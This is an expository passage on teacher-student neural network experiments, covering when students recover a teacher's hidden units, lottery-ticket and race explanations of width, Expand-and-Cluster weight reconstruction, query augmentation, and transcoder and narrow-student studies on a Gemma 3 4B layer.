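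A stricter test is whether a student reaches zero loss. For a ReLU student with one hidden layer, this would mean finding all of the teacher's boundaries. Sandbrink and colleagues measured how often students reached zero loss, defined as a loss below $10^{-18}$, for their three kinds of teacher. In the cone teachers, every incoming weight vector lies within 22.5° of a common direction. The table gives the share of finished runs in which equal-width ReLU students succeeded.

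| Teacher units $M$ | Input dimension $d$ | Very different directions, mixed signs | Random | Narrow cone, all readouts +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 64.8% | 48.3% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 50.5% | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 2 | 3.0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 80.5% | 73.8% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 82.1% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 48.0% |

Students fail more often as the teacher gets larger and succeed more often as the number of input dimensions grows from 2 to 8. Except at $M=16$, teachers with very different units are the easiest and cone teachers the hardest. This fits the earlier point that similar units leave only a small error for training to use in separating them.

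The order was the same for softplus and for tanh in nearly every setting, but the size of the effect varied a lot. With $M=8$ and $d=2$, softplus students succeeded in 34% of runs on teachers with very different units and in none of 1,500 runs on cone teachers. Tanh students with four or more input dimensions succeeded in at least 90% of runs on all three kinds of 4-unit teacher.

Sandbrink and colleagues list 1,500 equal-width runs for each setting, but ten teachers with 50 students each make only 500, and they don't explain the difference. At $d=16$, close to 500 of the 1,500 runs are missing for every activation function and kind of teacher, which suggests that a whole batch is absent. The drop in success between $d=8$ and $d=16$ may therefore not be real. At $M=16$, only about 300 ReLU runs finished for each kind of teacher. The analysis also included every saved run without checking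 that it had converged, so some failures, especially with large teachers, may be students that were still improving.

### Units that leave the data

Sandbrink and colleagues sorted the failures into two types. In an out-of-bounds minimum, at least one ReLU unit's boundary lies outside the region that the inputs cover, so the unit is either off or linear on all the data. In an interior minimum, all the boundaries cross the data but the student is still stuck. Teachers with very different units led to fewer out-of-bounds units and more interior minima than the other two kinds of teacher.

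A unit can leave the data when it has a negative readout in a region where the student's output is too low. Gradient descent can reduce the error by raising the readout towards positive values, and also by lowering the unit's bias, which reduces its activation and pushes its boundary outwards. If the boundary passes the last input before the readout changes sign, the unit switches off permanently. With 10,000 Gaussian inputs, this happens when the boundary is a little under 4 standard deviations from the centre. A unit that is on for every input can return, but only if its readout has the right sign for the remaining error.

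In theory, unlimited data would remove this danger. Sandbrink and colleagues analysed one student unit learning from one teacher unit under an idealised training rule that always keeps the readout at its best value. They found no spurious minima with unlimited Gaussian inputs. However, some training paths moved the student's boundary far out before it came back, and a finite dataset would have trapped those students on the way.

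Ordinary gradient flow on finite data did much worse. The chance of success depended strongly on the initial angle between the student and teacher units. Students that started too far away turned further from the teacher unit and left the data. No student that started with the wrong readout sign succeeded, whatever its angle.

A conservation law makes this last result inevitable. For a ReLU unit trained by gradient flow with the same learning rate for all weights, $a^2-\lVert w\rVert^2-b^2$ never changes. Sandbrink and colleagues started these students with $\lVert w\rVert=0.1$, $b=0$ and $a=\pm0.1$, so the conserved quantity was zero. The readout $a$ could then reach zero only if the incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ did too, which takes infinitely long under gradient flow, so a readout that started with the wrong sign kept it. A readout can change sign only if it starts smaller in magnitude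 than the incoming weights.

The law also suggests a remedy. If the readouts, incoming weights and biases learn at the relative speeds $s_a$, $s_w$ and $s_b$, the conserved quantity becomes

$$\frac{a^2}{s_a}-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{s_w}-\frac{b^2}{s_b}.$$

A large $s_a$ makes the first term small, so more units can change the sign of their readouts. One example is a student with 4 units and 2 inputs, whose initial weights are drawn from normal distributions with the usual Glorot variances, $2/(d+K)$ for incoming weights and $2/(K+1)$ for readouts. With equal learning speeds and biases starting at zero, about a third of its units could never change the sign of their readouts. Making the readouts learn ten times as fast reduces this to about 6%.

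Sandbrink and colleagues tried such a change, speeding up the readouts and output bias and slowing down the hidden units' biases by the same factor. Success rates rose substantially for all three kinds of teacher, and fewer units went out of bounds. The opposite change lowered the success rates.

Adam, a training rule that adds momentum and adjusts the step size separately for each weight, did no better than gradient flow. The conservation law doesn't hold under Adam, so the freedom to change sign can't be enough by itself to improve the results. Adam also lets the biases move as readily as the readouts, which may be why units still leave the data.

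The signs of the teacher's readouts affect how students fail. With two teacher units, the idealised rule and unlimited data, students always succeeded when both readouts had the same sign. When the signs differed, some students ended with both units on the same teacher unit and missed the other. With ordinary training on finite data, same-sign teachers were instead slightly harder to recover than teachers with differing signs. The extra failures probably come from units that leave the data, since the idealised setting excludes them.

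Results from larger networks fit this explanation. Sandbrink and colleagues gave the teachers with very different units readouts that all had the same sign, and gave the cone teachers an even mix of signs. In both cases the success rate was only slightly higher than for the original cone teachers, so an easy teacher needs both varied directions and varied signs. Training with same-sign teachers consistently led to more out-of-bounds units, while training with mixed-sign teachers led to more interior minima.

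However, similar teacher units are not always a disadvantage. When the units of a 4-unit teacher had exactly parallel boundaries, students succeeded more often than with the ordinary cone teachers. Parallel boundaries allow several perfect solutions. The gain came from fewer interior minima, although more units left the data.

### Do the units that start closest win?

Many of these results fit the idea that success depends on lucky starting weights. The best-known version comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Researchers had long known that they could remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but that the smaller network then trained poorly from a new random start. Frankle and Carbin found that it could train well if they reset its remaining weights to their original starting values. They called such a subnetwork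 a winning ticket and conjectured, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets.

Tian and colleagues restated this in teacher-student terms. In their account, the winning ticket is the set of student units that happen to start close to the teacher's units. Resetting those units to their starting weights would let them find the same teacher units again, while new random weights would remove this advantage. A wide student has more units, so it is more likely to have one that starts close to each teacher unit.

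Their evidence is that the student units that best matched the teacher after training had usually ranked well early on, especially after the first pass through the data. But a lazy student, whose units barely move, would also keep its initial ranking, so the rank is informative only where the correlations also rise substantially. They did so most clearly in the lowest layer. If the rank after one pass predicts the final match better than the rank at the start, some of the luck also depends on what happens early in training.

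A controlled experiment by Tian and colleagues gives more direct support. They placed 20 student units at adjustable distances from a teacher's 20 units. The student had 2, 5 or 10 times as many units as the teacher. When the incoming weights of the placed units started close to the teacher's, the readouts of the remaining units soon became small. When they started far away, good initial readouts did not compensate for the distance. The placed units kept any initial lead in readout size but did not increase it.

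Sandbrink and colleagues tested whether a student's starting point predicts its success when its units are not placed by hand. They computed each student's initial overlap with its teacher, using the best one-to-one pairing of units, and compared the 50 students of each teacher. The overlap predicted better than chance which students would reach the global minimum and which would end with units out of bounds, but not which would end in an interior minimum.

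The overlap also helps explain why cone teachers are hard. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that, for two teacher units in a plane at an angle $\theta$, the expected overlap with a random student is proportional to $\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0.20 at 22.5° and 0.71 at 90°. In lottery terms, a teacher with very different units has more winning tickets. The expected overlap is zero when both teacher units point the same way, because swapping the student's units between them changes nothing and neither pairing is better.

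Across other settings, though, overlap and success move in opposite directions. The overlap shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows, yet success with random 4-unit teachers rises from 48% at $d=2$ to 79% at $d=8$. With more teacher units, the overlap tends to grow, partly because it is a sum over them, but success falls. A lucky start can help one student do better than another with the same teacher, but it doesn't explain why some settings are harder than others.

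Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested the lottery idea. They trained 4-unit students on a 4-unit teacher and kept the starting weights that led to success, which are the winning tickets. They then added one random unit and trained again from the same starting weights. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded, so containing a winning ticket does not guarantee success. The added unit changes the student's output, which changes the error that every other unit receives.

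Counting tickets also overestimates the benefit of width. A student with 5 units contains 5 subnetworks of 4 units, and a student with 8 contains 70. If each subnetwork were an independent ticket and 60% of 4-unit students failed, the failure rate would be $0.6^5\approx8\%$ for 5 units and less than one in a quadrillion for 8. Martinelli and colleagues estimated the real failure rate at width 4 from 4,000 runs and found that the rate falls far more slowly with width than this method predicts. Subnetworks share units, so they don't succeed or fail independently. Predictions came closer when only subnetworks with no units in common counted as separate tickets, or when each unit counted as a ticket. The measured rates lay between these two predictions.

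None of this contradicts Frankle and Carbin's original finding about pruned networks. Trainable subnetworks are easy to explain in a teacher-student experiment, because, as *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out, a specialised student wider than its teacher always contains smaller subnetworks that have learned the teacher's units equally well. But pruning happens after training, when the other units have become harmless, and at the start of training this outcome is not guaranteed.

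Martinelli and colleagues favor the explanation that width helps because extra units turn minima into saddles. In one demonstration, a student with 3 units learned from a teacher with 4 and got stuck at a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$. They repeated the run from the same start with one unit split into two nearly equal halves. The new student followed almost the same path and slowed near the same loss, but then the halves separated and the student matched all four teacher units. The 3-unit student had too few units for a perfect fit, so this run illustrates the escape but doesn't show how often adding units helps students that already have enough.

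Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, keeps the idea of a lucky start but makes the units compete. In a ReLU network with small starting weights, units first turn towards directions that are useful for the task. Let $s_k$ be the length of unit $k$'s incoming weights times the length of its readout weights, and $\delta_k$ the angle between its incoming weights and its target direction. Before the loss falls,

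$$s_k(t)\propto e^{\,\eta\,g\,t\cos\delta_k},$$

where $g$ is the strength of the pull towards the target. Units that share a target therefore grow at different rates. If two units start at the same size with cosines of 0.5 and 0.4, the second has grown about 250-fold by the time the first has grown 1,000-fold. The leading units then reduce the error, which weakens the pull on all the others, so the stragglers stay small.

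A unit in a race, unlike a lottery ticket, can lose because of what its neighbours do. This could explain why adding one unit spoils a winning start. The added unit may grow first and remove the error that an original unit needed to find its teacher unit. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise suggest that very different teacher units pull student units in different directions, which reduces interference.

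Pinson tested the account on networks with 250 hidden units that sorted greyscale CIFAR-10 images into two groups, one of aeroplanes and cats and the other of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small starting weights, a unit's initial angle to its target predicted much of its final size, and the angle shortly before the loss fell predicted very well which units would end up largest. Merging nearly parallel units reduced the network to 150 units and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With larger, more conventional starting weights, or with 2,000 images, the angle still predicted final size, but the exponential growth was less clear and merging units did raise the loss.

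Even in theory, the units that grow fastest early in training don't always end up largest. Some groups of units learn later than others because their examples affect them more weakly, and the target directions can move once the loss starts to fall. The derivation also assumes that the set of examples that activate a unit stays fixed as the units grow, which Martinelli and colleagues call a very specific condition. Since Pinson's experiments have no teacher, they show which units grow large, but not whether those units match the ones a perfect solution would need.

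## Reconstructing the teacher from several wide students

The match rates so far come from comparing students with a teacher whose weights are known. A harder test is to rebuild the teacher from its students alone and use its weights only to check the result. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli and colleagues did this for teachers whose width they treated as unknown. The problem also interests neuroscientists, who want to infer a circuit's wiring from recordings, and computer security researchers, who worry that outsiders could copy a deployed model by querying it.

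### How Expand-and-Cluster works

For a teacher with one hidden layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time on the teacher's outputs, and pick a width at which the loss gets close to zero.
2. Train $N$ students of that width from different random starts, each to the lowest loss that ordinary training can reach.
3. Pool the hidden units of all the students and group them by their incoming weights. Each unit starts as its own group, and the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members merge, again and again. For ReLU units, use the cosine distance. If the activation function allows reversed copies, first flip signs so that one chosen weight is positive in every unit.
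4. Stop merging at the point that gives the most groups with at least $\gamma N$ units, where $\gamma$ is a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. Discard the smaller groups, and any group whose members point in very different directions. (Units with incoming weights near zero are close together but can point anywhere.)
5. Replace each remaining group with a single unit, using the incoming weights from the group's lowest-loss student. If that student has several copies, average their incoming weights and add up their readouts.
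6. For ReLU, softplus and similar activations, fit an affine correction $\Theta x+c$ by linear regression, so that the rebuilt network's output agrees with the students' even if some units are reversed.
7. Train the rebuilt network a little longer on the teacher's outputs. This step also sets the biases, which Martinelli and colleagues couldn't read off the groups reliably.

Students A and B from the first worked example, together with a third perfect student, E, show how the grouping works. E has one unit at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) and an idle one at (−2, 1).

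| Incoming weights | Units in A | Units in B | Units in E | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $N=3$ and $\gamma=0.8$, a group needs at least three units, so only the teacher's two directions are kept. With $\gamma=0.5$, the group at (1, 1) would also be kept, even though both its units come from student B, because the rule counts units rather than students. This mistake does little harm here because the two readouts, 3 and −3, sum to zero, so the rebuilt network just has one extra unit that doesn't affect its output.

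Units that recur across students are probably the teacher's, because every zero-loss student must contain each teacher unit, up to the symmetries of the activation function. The direction of a zero group, whose units together add nothing to the output, depends on that student's random start rather than on the teacher's output. With 784 inputs, random directions are nearly orthogonal, so leftover units from different students rarely form a group by accident, though they often would with two inputs.

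The argument fails if the loss is well above zero. In the six-unit local minimum that Safran and Shamir found, five student units settle about 18° from teacher units, so students stuck there could also produce groups, but with the wrong weights. The method can also miss weak teacher units, because students learn them late. If training stops before enough students have learned a weak unit, its group is too small to keep.

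### Constructed teachers

Martinelli and colleagues first tried a teacher with 4 inputs and 4 hidden units. They trained 20 students at each width of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. None of the 4-unit students reached zero loss. From the wider students, Expand-and-Cluster rebuilt a network with exactly 4 hidden units and zero loss to within machine precision.

With enough runs, a student of the same width as the teacher can succeed, and it then matches the teacher without any clustering. For one teacher with 4 units and 16 inputs, 2 of 1,024 such runs succeeded. With the same total compute, 72 of 128 runs succeeded when the students were eight times as wide.

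The broader test used the 150 constructed teachers with XOR-like functions, which have 2, 4 or 8 units and between 2 and 32 inputs. A teacher counted as identified if the rebuilt network's error was at most $10^{-14}$. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the procedure identified 118 teachers, or 79%. In 111 of those cases, the rebuilt network had the right number of units. In the other seven, it had up to four extra units, which were easy to recognise as idle or constant.

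Wide students had the most trouble with teachers that have many units relative to their number of inputs. Some of those students had not finished training. For a teacher with 8 units and 2 inputs, the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day, so the 79% partly reflects when training was stopped. These teachers also have many similar units, which Sandbrink and colleagues found hardest for equal-width students.

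### Teachers trained on images

The next teachers had learned to classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each teacher had one hidden layer, and the students were four times as wide. The table gives the average cosine distance between teacher units and rebuilt units, converted to the equivalent angle.

| Dataset | Activation | Teacher units | Extra units | Typical angle |
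|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softplus plus sigmoid | 256 | 0.8% | 1.2° |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 256 | 8% | 1.6° |
| MNIST | Tanh | 128 | 4% | 0.9° |
| MNIST | Softplus | 64 | 8% | 1.0° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 12% | 1.7° |
| MNIST | GELU | 64 | 8% | 1.0° |
| MNIST | Leaky ReLU | 64 | 1% | 1.1° |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus plus sigmoid | 64 | 4% | 0.5° |
| FashionMNIST | Sigmoid | 64 | 17% | 6.7° |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 28% | 3.1° |
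| FashionMNIST | Tanh | 64 | 11% | 0.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus plus sigmoid | 64 | 0% | 5.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | Sigmoid | 64 | 6% | 4.2° |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus | 64 | 6% | 9.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 92% | 4.0° |

The students learned the directions of hundreds of units from only the teacher's ten outputs, usually to within a few degrees. The size of the network is less certain. In their abstract, Martinelli and colleagues report an overhead of less than 10% in the number of units, which holds for ten of the fifteen teachers. For the ReLU teacher on CIFAR-10, the procedure returned about 123 units, almost twice the teacher's 64.

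A low average distance can also hide a missing unit. For the softplus teacher on MNIST, the appendix reports a slightly different result, with an average cosine distance of 0.0108 and a worst case of 0.68 (an angle of about 71°). One miss of that size among 64 units accounts for nearly all of the average, so the rebuilt network apparently recovered 63 of the teacher's units almost perfectly and missed one completely.

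Martinelli and colleagues left the corner pixels of MNIST images out of the clustering, because students can't learn the weights on pixels that are nearly always black.

Equal-width students of the MNIST teachers mostly got stuck at high loss, with incoming weights unlike their teachers'. Tanh seemed to be an exception, which agrees with the high success rates that Sandbrink and colleagues found for equal-width students of small tanh teachers.

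Reconstruction also works with images unlike those the teacher was trained on. Martinelli and colleagues queried an MNIST teacher with 64 units using FashionMNIST images. The typical angle was 1.2° and the overhead 11%, about as good as with MNIST images. The queries must return the teacher's numerical outputs, either the raw values or the class probabilities, because the most likely class alone isn't enough.

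### Deeper teachers, one layer at a time

For deeper teachers, the procedure rebuilds the lowest hidden layer first. It then fixes that layer's incoming weights, trains a new set of students on top of it, and repeats this for each layer. New students are needed because units in the higher layers line up with the teacher's only at extremely low losses, which is consistent with Tian's finding that the lowest layer matches best. An earlier version used the same students for every layer. It could find groups in the upper layers of a small three-layer teacher only by allowing angles of up to 30° within a group, and Martinelli and colleagues abandoned it as too brittle.

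With restarts, the procedure rebuilt an MNIST teacher with three hidden layers of 30 units each, using students three times as wide. The layer sizes were correct except for four extra units in the last hidden layer. The rebuilt network's loss was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained from random weights. But the procedure used 50 students per layer, or 150 training runs for a network with 90 hidden units. Results for a small convolutional teacher were good but preliminary. The symmetries of residual layers, which most modern image networks use, still need to be worked out.

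### Why pruning doesn't find the teacher

Pruning is the natural alternative to Expand-and-Cluster because it also turns a wide network into a narrow one. Martinelli and colleagues tested three pruning methods on a tanh teacher with 128 units trained on MNIST, starting from students four times as wide. Two of the methods, simple magnitude pruning and the iterative procedure from the lottery ticket work, remove individual weights. The third, OTOv2, removes whole units, using a penalty that pushes them towards zero. They ran each method ten times with different settings, to match the ten students that Expand-and-Cluster used.

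No pruning run reached both the teacher's size and a low imitation error. The two weight-pruning methods aren't designed to remove whole units, and neither removed any. OTOv2 removed units but lost accuracy in shrinking to the teacher's size. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that shrinking a network step by step returns it to the rough loss surface of narrow students, where it gets stuck.

Another likely reason is that pruning methods evaluate units within a single student, where duplicates are all useful and cancelling units like student B's can look important. Comparing several students avoids both problems.

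Expand-and-Cluster also needed little tuning. On the same teacher, it worked with minimum group sizes from $0.3N$ to $N$ and with limits on the angle within a group from 10° to 75°. It failed only when the angle limit was 1°. For MNIST teachers with 10, 30 and 60 units, five students were enough to keep the overhead within 10%.

### Selecting units from activations alone

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* takes a different approach, which uses one student and only the statistics of its hidden activity. It first reduces every activation to its sign, so each input produces a pattern of $K$ pluses and minuses, and records the frequency $p(\phi)$ of each pattern $\phi$. If only some of the units are kept, several full patterns may look the same. Their combined probability is then shared equally among them, which gives an approximate distribution $\bar p(\phi)$. The mapping entropy measures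 what has been lost:

$$S_{\text{map}}=\sum_\phi p(\phi)\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)} .$$

For a given number of units, the best selection is the one with the smallest mapping entropy. The calculation uses neither the teacher nor the labels.

The tests used erf teachers with orthonormal units, and fixed readouts that let several student units copy the same teacher unit. When the student units were exact copies set by hand, the best selection contained one copy of each teacher unit, which was 2 of 10 units in a small student and 5 of 25 in a larger one. In trained students, the smallest selection that covered all the teacher units equally had 4 of 10 units in the small student and 15 of 25 in the larger one, even though the trained units were very close to the teacher's, typically within an angle of about 2° in the small student. The method keeps extra copies because of small leftover differences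 between them, whereas clustering would merge them.

Even the result for exact copies is fragile. With two orthonormal teacher units and Gaussian inputs, the four sign patterns are equally likely. Keeping two copies of the same teacher unit therefore loses almost nothing by this measure, because $\bar p$ stays nearly equal to $p$. The correct pair does better by only about 0.00003 on the 30,000 examples used, and only because the pattern frequencies differ by chance. This probably explains why, at a mismatch of 0.1 (an angle of about 6°), the best pair already consisted of two copies of the same teacher unit.

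The method does better as a guide to pruning. In a 30-unit network trained to tell randomly shifted 1s from 7s, its selections of 3 to 12 units usually classified far more accurately than most random selections of the same size. The advantage faded for larger selections. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* doesn't compare the method with pruning rules that use the labels or the loss, so its practical value is unclear.

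### A low training loss can mislead

Expand-and-Cluster depends on students that match the teacher's function, but a low loss on the queries doesn't guarantee that match. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) increased the teacher from 256 to 512 hidden units, again using MNIST images as queries and students four times as wide as the teacher. The training loss fell to about $10^{-4}$, but the reconstruction failed, with an average cosine distance of 0.72. The same students had a loss of about 5 on FashionMNIST images, so they had learned to imitate the teacher only on digits.

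Beiser and colleagues suspect that 60,000 queries are too few to pin down the teacher's 407,000 weights and biases. Comparing these two counts can't show whether they are right, because each query returns ten numbers, and the same images had been enough for a 256-unit teacher with over 200,000 weights. The queries must also vary enough to move each unit's weighted sum through the curved part of its activation function.

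Ordinary ways of varying images did not do this well enough. With random rotations, the average cosine distance fell to 0.0175, but the worst unit was still at 0.87. Adding random noise between −1 and 1 to every pixel also failed. Biased noise made it possible to recover all 512 units, with a worst cosine distance of about $3\times10^{-7}$. This method adds values between 0 and 1 to every pixel in one copy of each image and values between −1 and 0 in another.

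For a unit with incoming weights $w$, unbiased noise between −1 and 1 changes the weighted sum by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt3$. Biased noise between 0 and 1 shifts the sum by $\tfrac12\sum_i w_i$ on average. If all 784 weights were equal, this shift would be $14\lVert w\rVert$, about 24 times the standard deviation from unbiased noise. If the weights added up to zero, there would be no average shift. Biased noise should therefore work best for teachers whose units respond to overall brightness.

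Beiser and colleagues also ran experiments using only 5,000 MNIST images. They could recover teachers of up to 32 units without augmentation and up to 256 with biased noise. To recover 512 units, they also had to stitch patches from different images into a three-by-three grid. They describe this as recovering networks with up to 100 times more parameters than data points. The ratio is about 81 for the 512-unit teacher and counts only the original images, whereas the students trained on 180,000 queries, all labelled by the teacher.

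### Equal-width students with better queries

Better queries may remove the need for extra units. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) recovered teachers using only students of the teacher's own size. They trained a group of these students, then used gradient descent on the inputs to find those on which the students disagreed most. The teacher labeled these inputs, the students trained on them, and the cycle repeated.

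For a teacher with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, 550,000 queries of this kind were enough to recover every weight to within $5\times10^{-5}$. The largest teacher had 512 hidden units and 1.6 million parameters, and the deepest had five hidden layers. Goldfeder and colleagues say this refutes Martinelli and colleagues' claim that equal-width students inevitably get stuck.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. When Goldfeder and colleagues trained equal-width students on the original 60,000 MNIST images, the largest weight error was 1.06, so this reconstruction also failed. With 550,000 random Gaussian inputs, the average error was small but the largest was 3.4. Their success therefore depends on the choice of queries. The teachers also differed. Goldfeder and colleagues used conventionally trained networks with 10 to 100 outputs, while many of the teachers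 that equal-width students failed to recover had a single output and an XOR-like function chosen to be difficult. Having several outputs may help because each teacher unit then has its own pattern of readouts, which makes the units easier to tell apart.

The equal-width method requires knowing the architecture in advance, whereas Expand-and-Cluster estimates the width. The equal-width method worked in at least two-thirds of runs for the teachers reported, but it struggled with standard ReLU because units switched off permanently. The main experiments therefore used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative sums. Deep networks with narrow layers were hard to recover even though they had few weights.

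Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on agreement between students. In their experiments, several students reached the same weights in every run that succeeded and in none that failed. Someone without access to the teacher's weights could use this agreement to tell whether a reconstruction had worked.

### Recurring units when the fit is imperfect

Students rarely reach near-zero loss when imitating large networks, so it matters whether the units that recur across students are still the right ones when the loss is higher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some evidence from language models. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce what one layer of a language model computes, with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. The layer is the teacher and the transcoder is the student, but this setup is far from the one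 the zero-loss theorems cover, because the transcoder's activity is constrained and its fit is imperfect.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose incoming and outgoing weights both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single unit in the original layer. They also checked which features recurred in a second transcoder trained from a different random initialization.

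| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that match one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

About 90% or more of the features that match a unit recur. Recurring features match a single unit less often as the transcoder gets wider, and at a million features, fewer than half do. Wide transcoders may also agree on other useful features, such as those that respond to one particular pair of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski found such features in transcoders but hardly ever in single units.

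Width did improve coverage. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the share of units matched by at least one feature with a cosine of 0.7 or more rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, then levelled off. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°. That is a much looser match than the few degrees Expand-and-Cluster usually achieved, but still far closer than expected by chance for weight vectors with thousands of entries.

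## How far the results carry over to networks trained on real data

Students have found their teacher's units under favourable conditions. A small network computes the target exactly, the labels contain little or no noise, and training brings the loss close to zero. The student usually has one hidden layer and more units than it needs, and the inputs reach every unit's boundary. Ordinary training on photographs or text violates most of these conditions. Experiments that use part of a real network as the teacher violate fewer, so they help show which conditions matter.

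### Exact targets, clean labels and near-zero loss

Nobody has found a small network that computes exactly how people label photographs or continue a sentence, and language models don't behave as if they were close to one. As a model grows, its loss tends to follow a pattern that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write as

$$L(x)=L_\infty+A\,x^{-\alpha},$$

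where $x$ is the model's size and $L_\infty$ is a floor that a larger model can't remove. The floor alone would not rule out a match. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the next word would still have some loss, just as a perfect student does on noisy labels. The problem is the other term, which shrinks slowly. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, dividing that term by ten would take a model about 2,000 times as large.

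A small remaining error matters because the student may have missed one of the teacher's units, as happens at the local minimum that Safran and Shamir found for six-unit teachers. Real data comes with no teacher to compare against, so a student stuck at such a minimum would appear to have trained successfully.

Label noise seems less serious. In Goldt and colleagues' equations, it makes the student's units fluctuate around the teacher's but doesn't change which units they approach. But the equations assume the noise is independent across examples. If people consistently mislabel one kind of image, a network can learn the mistake as part of the function.

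Experiments with unrealistic teachers can still isolate a cause. Tian varied how strongly each teacher unit affected the output and held everything else fixed, which nobody can do with the unknown process behind a set of photographs. A single artificial teacher can also refute a general claim, as the three-unit teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues does for the idea that enough width removes every spurious minimum. But a positive result, such as students recovering random orthogonal units, shows only that recovery is possible, not that it is common.

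### When the target is larger than the student

Practical networks may well be narrower than their targets. Many researchers who study the inside of language models think these models represent more features than they have units, with each feature spread over several units and each unit responding to several unrelated features. They call this superposition. If they are right, $K$ is smaller than $M$ in teacher-student terms, and the student can't copy every teacher unit.

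Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied this case for orthonormal teachers with erf units, readouts of 1 and Gaussian inputs. They proved that the best one-unit student has incoming weights of length $1/\sqrt{2M-1}$ that point along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, with a readout of $M$, or in the opposite direction, with a readout of $-M$. These values also describe the plateau that Saad and Solla found, so an equal-width student on that plateau does exactly as well as the best one-unit student.

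When one unit averages $m$ teacher units in this way, the mean squared error is

$$E(m)=\frac2\pi\left(m\arcsin\tfrac12-m^2\arcsin\tfrac1{2m}\right).$$

The gradient is zero when each unit of a student with several units either copies one teacher unit or averages a separate group of them. Şimşek and colleagues proved that in the best of these arrangements, $K-1$ student units copy one teacher unit each and the last averages the remaining teacher units, with an error of $E(M-K+1)$.

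In a simple example, a teacher has 16 units and a student has 4. Three student units each copy one teacher unit, and the fourth averages the other 13, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{13}\approx0.28$ to each. The student matches only 3 of the 16 teacher units, or 19%, but leaves only 3.6% of the variance in the teacher's output unexplained. Most of that fit comes from averaging, because a single unit that averages all 16 would leave 4.5% unexplained.

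Şimşek and colleagues then ran gradient flow from 20 random starts in each setting. When the student had less than about 0.46 times as many units as the teacher, every run ended with $K-1$ copies and one average. When the ratio was above about 0.6, every run ended with each student unit close to a different teacher unit, but shifted slightly to make up for the teacher units left uncopied. Between those ratios, both outcomes occurred. For a student with 8 units, this means seven copies and one average when the teacher has 18 or more units, and eight shifted copies when it has 13 or fewer.

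The shifted copies have the lower loss only when the student's width is more than about 0.75 times the teacher's. At ratios between 0.6 and 0.75, gradient flow therefore settled every time on a solution with higher loss than a known alternative. ReLU students behaved similarly, though their units were not exact copies or averages.

The averaging unit is a simple model of a unit that responds to many unrelated things, but the setting is a poor model of superposition in language models for two reasons. First, all the teacher's units are equally important, so nothing determines which ones the student should copy. Second, they respond to almost every input, whereas most features of text, such as a particular name, are absent from most sentences. Features that rarely occur together can share units with little interference, so a narrow network trained on text has options that this student doesn't.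 Şimşek and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for unequal readouts, non-orthogonal teachers or inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

### A language model's own units as the teacher

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested narrow students on a real teacher in an appendix to their transcoder study. They froze one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 hidden units and 2,560 inputs and outputs, and trained students of the same design on its outputs. Each student saw about 330 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The units are gated, which means that each multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through an activation function:

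$$h(x)=\mathrm{GELU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

When such a unit is strongly active, it responds mainly to the direction $u+g$ or $u-g$, so Shabalin and Piotrowski used these directions as its incoming weights. They counted a student unit as matching a teacher unit when its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the teacher unit's.

| Student units | Width ratio | Teacher units matched | Student units that are copies, if matches are one-to-one | How well activity predicts a match (AUC) |
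|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 1 | 72.6% | 73% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 1/2 | 28.2% | 56% | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 1/4 | 6.3% | 25% | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 1/8 | 0.9% | 7% | 0.94 |

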